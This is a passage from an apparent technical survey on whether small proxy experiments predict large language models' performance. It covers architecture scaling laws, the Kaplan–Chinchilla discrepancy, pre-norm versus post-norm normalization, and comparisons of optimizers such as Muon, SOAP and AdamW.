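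A slope measures how fast a design improves, and a level measures how good it is at a given size. Developers need the level at the target size, and they can extrapolate it from a slope only if the line stays straight. Slopes are also hard to compare because a design that starts with a low loss has less room to improve, so its line tends to be flatter even if no other design ever overtakes it. This may partly explain the Mixture of Softmaxes' lower slope.

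The Switch Transformer's slope of 0.23 is misleading. It is the second lowest of the eleven published, yet the model's loss was the lowest, or tied for the lowest, at every size from tiny to large. For the XL version, the team doubled the layers and quadrupled the experts, but the loss got worse, which pulled the slope down. In a footnote, they call this scaling "pretty sub-optimal" and advise readers to take the point with a pinch of salt.

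### The same loss with different abilities

The large standard Transformer, the XL Funnel Transformer and the XL MLP-Mixer all had a pretraining loss of 1.61, but after fine-tuning they scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 on SuperGLUE. As ALBERT grew from small to large, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SQuAD score fell from 77.1 to 27.3. Tay and colleagues suspect that sharing parameters between the encoder and the decoder, which they added themselves, partly caused the drop.

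They explain the convolutional models' results more specifically. Many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of text, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. An encoder with attention can match words across the two pieces directly, but a small convolutional filter covers only a few neighbouring tokens. Predicting the next words of a web page rarely depends on such comparisons, so this weakness hardly affects the loss.

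Lourie and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same mix of data, even when the architecture is randomized. The two results are easier to reconcile if we set aside designs that replace, approximate or shorten attention. Five designs with ordinary attention in Tay's table (Switch, Universal, Mixture of Softmaxes, GLU and the standard Transformer) have a version with a loss between 1.66 and 1.75, and those versions all scored between 73.4 and 74.5 on SuperGLUE. The large MLP-Mixer had a loss of 1.73 but scored 47.8. Loss is probably a fair proxy for ability only when the candidates handle information between tokens in the same way.

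### One training recipe for every design

The shared settings make the architectures easier to compare, but they closely followed those of T5, a family of standard Transformers, and may suit that design best. A badly chosen learning rate can make an architecture appear to scale badly, so thorough tuning might remove some of the reversals. Models of every size also trained for the same number of steps, although the XL Transformer has 180 times as many parameters as the tiny one. The XL models may therefore still have been far from fully trained when they were ranked.

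The evidence for any single design is thin, because each was tested at only three to five sizes, with one published result per size. Some of the scores are noisy. GLU's SuperGLUE score went from 74.5 at base to 74.3 at large and then to 82.9 at XL, while its loss fell steadily. Failures as large as Performer's are much too big to be noise, but the Evolved Transformer's decline is less certain to be real.

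### Gains that grow with compute

Tay's slopes show that designs scale differently, but not how much compute one design saves over another. Gundlach and colleagues measured this in their study of LSTMs and Transformers. If an old method uses $C$ operations and a new one matches its performance with $C/f(C)$ operations, then $f(C)$ is the new method's gain. An innovation is scale-independent if $f$ stays constant and scale-dependent if $f$ changes with compute.

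They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Using a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much each component reduced the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. SwiGLU, a newer activation function, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its vectors, reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original method. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5 percent difference, and no component reduced compute by as much as a factor of 2.

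Multiplying the separate efficiency gains from four components gives 3.55, but reverting all four at once made the Transformer only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. Developers who test components one at a time can therefore overestimate their combined value at any model size, even without a ranking reversal.

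To see whether the gains change with compute, the team fitted $L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ to each architecture's best loss at each compute budget, where 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the version with the four older components. When two methods follow such laws with exponents $\alpha_{\text{old}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{new}}$, the gain grows as

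$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

Between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the gain grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Between the two Transformers, the power is 0.04, so the gain grows by about 10 percent per tenfold increase. The team treats the modern components as scale-independent, which is reasonable for their range of sizes. But over a further millionfold increase in compute, that 10 percent growth would compound to a factor of 1.8.

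Extrapolating to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical amount of computation for training a notable model in 2023, they estimate that training had become 3,360 times as efficient as with LSTMs. The move to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data contributes 3.7, and the scale-independent innovations together contribute 2.6. This is a very long extrapolation from experiments that took three days on eight GPUs. If the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations is held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter lowers the total to 485, while widening it by a quarter raises the total to 35,860. The team warns that there is little research on scaling LSTMs, and that better settings might bring them closer to Transformers.

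Very few innovations produced the scale-dependent gains in this study. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, instead counts "many" past improvements as scale-dependent. How many there are matters for anyone who runs ablations at a single small size, because one measurement cannot distinguish a constant gain from a growing one. It can also miss a ranking reversal. The LSTM and the Transformer are nearly an example, since their fitted curves, extended downwards, meet near $10^{13}$ operations, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, and below that the LSTM would look like the better design.

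The evidence on mixture-of-experts models, such as the Switch Transformer, conflicts. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the returns from adding experts diminish at very large scale, while Krajewski and colleagues found in 2024 that models with many small experts can cut compute by up to 40 times (both surveyed in Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, 2025). The conflict may come partly from the data, because Clark's team used fixed datasets as the models grew, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) points out. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, which makes prediction from a small proxy easier.

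Small runs can predict the efficiency gain within one family of mixture-of-experts models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a law to more than 300 models and predicted that one with 17.5 billion parameters would be over seven times as efficient as a model without experts. The trained model was as efficient as predicted.

### Recurrent networks and hybrids

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the text length. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size, and newer versions scale much better than the LSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can process many tokens in parallel during training. It reached a lower loss than the Transformer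 at the same compute, throughout a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

The xLSTM seems to lead because its operations take less compute, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When each architecture had the best size for its budget, models of equal size had about equal loss. Both architectures used a training recipe originally made for the xLSTM, and most runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute. Either choice could have inflated the lead, though neither obviously explains why it held at every scale.

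In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the best architecture changed with model size. They compared a Transformer, a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five Chinchilla ratios from 0.5 to 8. In the fitted scaling laws, the purely recurrent network had the lowest loss at small sizes and the hybrid had the lowest at medium and large ones. A developer who extrapolated these laws to large sizes would therefore have chosen the hybrid, even though the recurrent network won at the smallest size.

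The team then built the hybrid with 7 billion parameters. It matched the accuracy of Olmo 3, a closely comparable Transformer, on the MMLU benchmark's exam questions after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. This confirms that the hybrid was a good choice, but the team did not train a purely recurrent network at that size, so the predicted reversal remains untested.

The differences between the architectures were also small. At 7 billion parameters, the predicted losses were 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.16 for the Transformer, and the actual losses were 2.14 and 2.17. The prediction for a Transformer with 32 billion parameters was off by 0.03, as much as the hybrid's actual lead at 7 billion. Merrill and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the three architectures' exponents. When they gave all three the same exponents, the hybrid's clearest advantage was that its constant $B$, which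 sets the size of the data penalty, was 12 percent lower than the Transformer's. With an exponent of 0.22, and everything else equal, the Transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

Other advantages shrink as models grow. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared standard attention with DeltaNet layers at four widths, using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 at a width of 128, by 2.55 at 256 and by 1.12 at 512, but higher by 0.10 at 1,024. The last difference is best treated as a tie, because changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of 0.29 in a related comparison. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that the small gain from a method of passing information between distant layers also shrank as models grew or trained longer.

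### Differences that small experiments miss

A proxy can also miss a difference that appears at larger scale. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which add to each token's internal state a weighted sum of that state and those of the three tokens before it. In earlier runs, which trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least 1 trillion tokens. At every size, the worst Transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The new runs also used better text, so it is unclear whether the difference emerged because there was more data or because the data was better.

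Canon layers saved roughly the same share of training tokens at each size in Transformers, but a shrinking share in gated linear attention, a simple recurrent design. At 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the savings were 25, 32 and 28 percent in Transformers and 62, 40 and 24 percent in gated linear attention.

Canon layers also changed how other designs ranked. Without them, Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points at the three sizes. Once both had Canon layers, the differences were 0.3 points or less and the lead changed sides. Much of Gated DeltaNet's apparent advantage therefore came from something that could be added to gated linear attention with under 0.2 percent more parameters. A larger proxy would not have revealed this, because the ranking depended on what other components the models had.

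Allen-Zhu had found Canon layers using a different kind of proxy: models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks designed to isolate skills such as recall and multi-step reasoning. These models showed a benefit that was not visible in ordinary pretraining at 1.3 billion parameters. The artificial tasks also reveal weaknesses that benchmark averages miss. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter gated linear attention model scored 68.0 on the 13 benchmarks, against 66.9 for a plain Transformer. But every recurrent model was worse than Transformers of its size at finding a birth year in a few statements mixed with only 500 unrelated tokens.

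The length of training matters for such skills too. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a Transformer with six hybrids, at sizes up to 477 million parameters. In three of the hybrids, half of the layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. Validation loss was nearly identical across all seven designs. After brief training, performance on long documents differed widely, with the largest window doing worst, but it converged with further training. The team argues that a large window already supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers are slow to learn to use earlier tokens. A briefly trained proxy would have exaggerated the differences between these designs on long documents.

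The Chinese laboratory MiniMax had the opposite experience. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that MiniMax's small hybrids, which combined full attention with a recurrent design called Lightning Attention, looked as good as full attention on the leading benchmarks. Clear deficits in multi-step reasoning appeared only at a larger scale. For M2, a later model with 230 billion parameters, the developers tested hybrids with sliding-window attention and chose full attention. Text length may explain the difference from Qiao's result. Qiao's models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the hybrid and full attention both scored 99 on two retrieval tests at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 72 against 90 on one of these tests and 93 against 99 on the other. On MMLU, even at M2's full size, the hybrid scored 85.6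 and full attention 85.5.

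## Where to place normalization layers, tested on models of 4 to 134 million parameters

Results like MiniMax's lead many developers to distrust small experiments and pay for larger ones. Lourie and colleagues argue that small models often give misleading results because researchers tune them badly, and that well-tuned models follow scaling laws down to 4 million parameters. They tested their method on whether a Transformer should normalize its signals before or after each sublayer, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle.

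### The dispute over model size and data

Part of the distrust comes from conflicting results by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. Both wrote the best number of parameters as a power of compute, $N^{*} \propto C^{a}$. Hoffmann's team put $a$ at 0.5. Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88, which the team lowered to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size.

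Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the source of the difference in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one choice after another. The table gives their exponents on one of two text collections and the corresponding recommended growth in model size for ten times the compute.

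| Set-up | Exponent $a$ | Growth in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

Kaplan's team left the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, out of its compute count. This understates compute by about 10 percent in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At Hoffmann's ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 5 million parameters should see only 100 million tokens in its whole run. Small models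 needed extra data to get through the warmup, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size seemed to grow fast. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred weight updates.

Hoffmann's team had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. The last row of the table is for a constant learning rate, which has no decay.

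*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers and makes up much of a tiny model. Pearce and Song trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table.

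All of these mistakes harm small models most. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets but by very little at large ones.

### Hundreds of configurations per size

Lourie and colleagues therefore tuned hyperparameters much more thoroughly than researchers usually do. They fitted the scaling law to Transformers with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, checked it during the project at 67 and 134 million, and kept the 268 million size for the final test. Each model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, a Chinchilla ratio of 1.6. They drew every configuration at random from wide ranges of seven hyperparameters, including the batch size and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They tried between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, and 64 at the largest.

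The team tested how much tuning a scaling law needs by fitting it to searches with 4, 16, 64 or 256 configurations per model size. No law was visible with 4 configurations, and the results with 16 were still too noisy for a reliable fit. The law was clear with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

After the full search, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character. Bits per character measure the same loss as before, but per character and with base-2 logarithms. If a token averages four characters, that error is about 0.012 in the usual loss per token.

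Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and all of them gave a reasonable law. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, who studied the best split of compute, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well the formula predicted loss. They perhaps undersell learning-rate decay by treating it as a mere refinement. Decay cut the mean squared error on the test models by 98 percent, so the typical error fell by a factor of about seven.

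### Why small models are harder to tune

The share of random configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best one was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random draws therefore have a 28 percent chance of including such a configuration at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger one. Reaching 73 percent at the smaller size takes 16 draws. Even a successful draw may not be good enough, since 0.1 bits per character is more than 20 times the typical error of the final law.

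The fixed threshold probably explains some of the improvement. The reducible part of the loss shrinks as models grow, so 0.1 bits per character becomes a larger fraction of it. A configuration whose reducible loss was higher than the best one's by the same percentage at every size would still move closer to it in absolute terms.

The team also measured the effective number of hyperparameters, which depends less on a chosen threshold. The idea comes from Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*. Let $x$ be the list of settings, $x^{*}$ the best list and $L^{*}$ its loss. Near the best settings, the average loss is approximately

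$$L(x) \approx L^{*} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x^{*})^{T} H\,(x-x^{*})$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction as the settings move away from the best ones. Its rank, $\gamma$, is the number of independent directions in which the loss rises, and serves as the effective number of hyperparameters. For example, if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, those two settings would count as one.

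The share of random configurations within a gap $\delta$ of the best loss is proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. When the gap is halved, 71 percent of these configurations still qualify if $\gamma$ is 1, 50 percent if it is 2, and 35 percent if it is 3. Random seeds add bell-shaped noise to the losses, and the combined distribution is called the noisy quadratic. Lourie, He and Cho tested it on a small language model, a fine-tuned text classifier and an image classifier, with 1,024 configurations of each. The distribution fitted the best third to half of the search space.

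In the newer experiments, $\gamma$ fell to 1 as models grew, while longer training had much less effect on it. But 1 was also the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, so the exact figure is uncertain. If the trend is right, larger models need far fewer random configurations to get equally close to the best loss. The expected gap after $M$ configurations is proportional to $M^{-2/\gamma}$. Lourie and colleagues calculate that 14 configurations at $\gamma = 1$ get as close as 100 at $\gamma = 2$ or 858 at $\gamma = 3$, assuming no seed noise and an equal spread of losses.

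### Pre-norm and post-norm

A Transformer layer has two sublayers, one for attention and one feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Each sublayer computes an update $F$ and adds it to its input $x$. A normalization layer, written LN, rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. The original Transformer of 2017 normalized after the addition (post-norm), while most later ones normalize only the input to $F$ (pre-norm):

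$$\text{post-norm: } x_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x + F(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{\text{next}} = x + F\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

In pre-norm, the gradient can travel back from the last layer to the first along the plain $x$ terms without passing through any normalization. In post-norm, it passes through a normalization at every sublayer. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) estimates that each normalization initially shrinks the gradient on this path by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The gradient would shrink to a quarter in a network with 2 layers and to about 1/4,000 in one with 12, so a shallow proxy could easily fail to show the problem.

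Researchers introduced pre-norm in 2018. A 2019 study favoured it in most settings but preferred post-norm for translation with plentiful data, and a theoretical analysis in 2020 largely settled the question. *Exploring Transformers for Large-Scale Speech Recognition* (2020) shows how a smaller run could mislead. A 12-layer post-norm model trained well on 4 to 8 GPUs, but training diverged on 32 or 64, where each batch was much larger. With pre-norm, the team trained 48 layers on 64 GPUs without trouble. *NormFormer* (2021) reported that most recent large language models used pre-norm.

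Lourie and colleagues asked whether small models could have given the answer sooner. They trained 128 random pre-norm configurations at each of three sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Because post-norm was harder to tune, they trained 511, 512 and 128 configurations of it at those sizes, respectively. They also randomly varied the number of attention heads and the number of layers, which ranged from 2 to 48. Before comparing the designs, they ran four diagnostics.

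The team first checked whether the search had come close to the best settings. If it had, the best losses should follow the noisy quadratic. They did for both designs, but the pattern covered fewer configurations in post-norm. For the 134-million-parameter models at the end of training, the team fitted the noisy quadratic to the best 50 percent of pre-norm configurations but only the best 10 percent of post-norm ones.

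The team also examined whether larger models were easier to tune, because otherwise good settings for them might be hard to find. As model size increased, pre-norm losses increasingly clustered near the best value. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its configurations stayed clustered around a worse loss. The learning rate may explain much of this difference. In a stress test with 64 sublayers, Chen and Wei found that post-norm tolerated rates up to 0.0003 and pre-norm up to 0.00765. If similar limits applied here, 63 percent of the randomly drawn rates would have been too high for post-norm, and 28 percent for pre-norm.

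The team then checked that loss was a fair basis for comparison. On several multiple-choice tests, pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had similar accuracy. They also fitted scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and used them to predict the losses at 134 million. The predictions were very good for pre-norm and reasonably good for post-norm.

### Two forecasts from the same runs

Pre-norm scaled better across the sizes tested. For larger models, the prediction depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss. If each design had its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but if both designs shared one, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so that test did not show which assumption was right.

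An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $n$ be the number of parameters in units of 4.2 million, and take two formulas for the loss in bits per character:

$$L_A = 0.60 + 0.90\,n^{-0.20} \qquad\qquad L_B = 0.50 + 1.00\,n^{-0.1725}$$

| Parameters | $L_A$ | $L_B$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million ($n$ = 1) | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0.000 |
| 34 million ($n$ = 8) | 1.194 | 1.199 | 0.005 |
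| 134 million ($n$ = 32) | 1.050 | 1.050 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 billion ($n$ = 256) | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.013 |
| 137 billion ($n$ = 32,768) | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.046 |

At the three sizes in the experiment, the formulas differ by at most 0.005, so a slightly luckier random search at one size could change which formula fits better. For very large models, the size penalties approach zero, leaving irreducible losses of 0.60 and 0.50. Small runs determine these two values poorly because a lower irreducible loss and a smaller exponent nearly cancel out within the measured range.

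Lourie and colleagues saw the same effect in their data. They fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs, at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the fitted irreducible losses varied widely. They conclude that developers should compare scaling laws near the measured sizes rather than simply pick the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

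Poor tuning also biases the forecast, in a direction that depends on which model sizes are poorly tuned. A search that misses the best settings usually gives too high a loss. Lourie and colleagues calculate the effect on a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to four evenly spaced sizes. For a forecast one step past the largest size, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the same amount, and an error at the smallest size shifts it by half as much in the opposite direction. Their formula implies that these multipliers grow from 1 and −0.5 to 2.5 and −2 at about 2 billion parameters, six doublings past 34 million. A design with badly tuned small models therefore appears to improve faster with size than it really does, which could have made post-norm look better. However, post-norm was tested with only a quarter as many configurations at 134 million parameters as at the smaller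 sizes, which could have made it look worse. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

### What the comparison cost

When training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By this count, the whole comparison of pre-norm and post-norm used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters. The 256 configurations at 134 million used as much as 4 of those runs, while all 639 configurations at 4 million used about 1 percent of one.

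This makes thorough tuning practical at the sizes that need it most. The team derived a formula for dividing a compute budget among model sizes, which generally assigns the most runs to the smaller models and the most compute to the larger ones. They have not yet tested the formula in an experiment.

### A question with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues had two opposite forecasts and had to use judgement to choose between them. They knew the accepted answer before they began, and they preferred the forecast that agreed with it. Their reasons are sensible. Pre-norm was ahead where the data were reliable, and a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice even if its best version is better. Assuming a shared irreducible loss is also defensible, since both designs trained on the same text, which is equally unpredictable for both. Still, a team facing the same curves in 2018 could have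 defended either choice. A question whose answer is still unknown would be a better test, especially if the team published its forecast before anyone trained the large models.

The accepted answer has become less settled. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reported that post-norm usually outperformed pre-norm when its training converged, so the forecast that post-norm would eventually win was not absurd. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared several 48-layer designs, each at its best learning rate. Plain post-norm was far behind, with a perplexity of 24.8 against 20.2 for pre-norm. But the paper's modified post-norm, also called KiteNorm, reached 19.1. It shrinks each sublayer's update, adds a second normalization and penalizes large internal values during training. It also had the lower perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters, 14.9 against 15.5.

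KEEL, Chen and Wei's modified post-norm, scored higher than pre-norm on average across 14 benchmarks at every depth from 64 to 1,024 sublayers. Trochelmann and colleagues found it slightly worse than pre-norm in their set-up, at 20.3 against 20.2. The small models' ranking of plain pre-norm and plain post-norm was therefore correct, but it did not rule out a better design that normalizes after the addition.

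Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, with the training data held fixed, because models with equal loss may differ in ability if they were trained on different data. They write that small experiments for choosing data have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes".

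## Whether new optimizers keep their advantage over AdamW as models grow

An optimizer uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight in a network, to adjust the weights and lower the loss. For years, almost all language-model developers used AdamW. Many newer optimizers beat it in small runs, and their inventors have often claimed that they train a model twice as fast. Researchers disagree about how much of that advantage remains in large models.

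### Scaling each weight or the whole matrix

At each step, AdamW changes a weight $w$ as follows:

$$w_{\text{next}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \frac{\eta\,m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and $v$ is a running average of their squares. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives weights with small gradients about as large a step as weights with large gradients. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ applies weight decay, which shrinks the weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at every step.

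AdamW does this for each weight separately, although most weights in a Transformer belong to matrices. Muon treats each matrix as a whole. It writes the matrix of averaged gradients as $U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ contain a set of directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each. It then uses approximately $UV^T$ as the update, which sets every strength to 1. Take this invented gradient:

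$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient matrix combines a pattern in which the two inputs act together, with strength 1.9, and one in which they act in opposition, with strength 0.1. On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its absolute value, which produces a matrix of ones and removes the weaker pattern. Muon's update is the identity matrix, in which both patterns have strength 1.

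SOAP tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient correlate. It rotates the gradient into coordinates where those correlations nearly disappear, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back. Kron multiplies the gradient by matrices that it adjusts during training. These matrix optimizers do more arithmetic per step than AdamW but are meant to need fewer steps.

### Ten alternatives against a well-tuned AdamW

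*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on Transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. All the models had 32 layers, so they differed only in width. The amount of training data ranged from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

The team suspected that many claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied a learning rate of 0.0006 from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. At 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

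The team therefore tuned every optimizer by coordinate descent. They tried a grid of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this for each hyperparameter until no new value met that threshold. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and data, and for six more they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best values with a fitted formula.

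Speedup here is the number of training tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, divided by the number that optimizer used. AdamW's number is estimated from a curve fitted to its loss as a function of tokens at each model size. At 130 million parameters and a data ratio of 1, Muon's loss was 3.464 and AdamW's was 3.529. AdamW reached 3.409 with twice the data, so it would have needed about 1.4 times the data to match Muon.

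That was about the largest speedup in the study. The matrix optimizers' advantage fell to roughly 1.3 times at 300 and 520 million parameters, then to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, a version of AdamW with a slightly different gradient average (Nesterov momentum) was about as fast as Muon. The matrix optimizers also didn't improve the largest models' benchmark scores. At a ratio of 8, AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98.

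These are the final losses for five of the optimizers. MARS, like AdamW, scales each weight separately.

| Optimizer | 130 million, ratio 1 | 130 million, ratio 8 | 520 million, ratio 1 | 520 million, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.529 | 3.262 | 3.110 | 2.913 |
| MARS | 3.537 | 3.247 | 3.101 | 2.906 |
| Muon | 3.464 | 3.240 | 3.073 | 2.900 |
| SOAP | 3.487 | 3.240 | 3.079 | 2.899 |
| Kron | 3.492 | 3.239 | 3.084 | 2.900 |

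A developer choosing an optimizer from the lowest-compute runs in the table would have picked Muon. In the highest-compute runs, which used about 130 times as much compute, Muon's loss was only 0.001 above the best. Ten optimizers, four matrix and six scalar, have published losses at both ends of this range. Every matrix optimizer beat every scalar one at both ends. Within the two groups, the low-compute runs predicted the better optimizer in only 11 of 20 pairs, excluding one tie, which brings the overall decision accuracy to 80 percent. The mistakes made little difference to loss, because the six scalar optimizers finished within 0.009 of each other and the four matrix optimizers within 0.005.

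Wen and colleagues also report that Muon is the best optimizer at low Chinchilla ratios, but that SOAP and Kron overtake it at a ratio of 8. The losses in the table are weak evidence for this, since the leads are smaller than the 0.003 that the team required before changing a hyperparameter. The runs at a ratio of 16 are better evidence, since SOAP beat Muon at both 130 and 300 million parameters. The team guesses that the running record of squared gradients, which Muon lacks, becomes more useful in long training.

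### Stopping before the learning rate falls

Wen and colleagues advise against saving compute by comparing two optimizers partway through their runs, because they saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

While the learning rate is high, each step overshoots a little, so the weights bounce around the values they are approaching, which adds to the loss. Most of this extra loss disappears when the learning rate decays. Suppose run A has a loss of 3.10 before the decay and run B has a loss of 3.12. If the decay removes 0.05 from A's loss and 0.09 from B's, A finishes at 3.05 and B at 3.03. Comparing the runs before the decay therefore favors the one that bounces less, which can depend on the optimizer, its learning rate or its weight decay. Changing only the weight decay can make the loss fall faster at first but then level off too high.

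Muon may be especially prone to this. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that Muon's updates stay the same size however close the weights are to a solution. This helps early in training, when some directions have weak gradients, but causes overshooting later unless the learning rate shrinks. A short run with a complete learning rate decay is therefore a better proxy than a long run stopped halfway, even if both see the same number of tokens. The short run still has a lower Chinchilla ratio than the target, so it can miss a change like the one from Muon to SOAP.

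### Batch size and a rival ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a study from about the same time, and reached a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS were the two best optimizers by a clear margin in their largest setting, which used models with 720 million parameters and batches of 1 million tokens. AdEMAMix adds a second, much longer average of past gradients to AdamW. MARS corrects each gradient by its change since the previous step, to cancel some of the noise.

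Wen and colleagues, who had found Muon well ahead of MARS, attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team never used batches smaller than 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, so optimizers that average out noise should benefit most from them. This plausibly explains AdEMAMix's success, but it doesn't fit MARS. In Semenov's experiments at 124 million parameters, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and rose to second place with batches of 262,000 tokens. Wen's team didn't test AdEMAMix, so their results aren't evidence against it.

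Batch size also explains less at 720 million parameters, where the two teams used similar batch sizes. Wen and colleagues point to tuning there. Semenov's team used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen's team generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters. Wen's team also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the embedding table.

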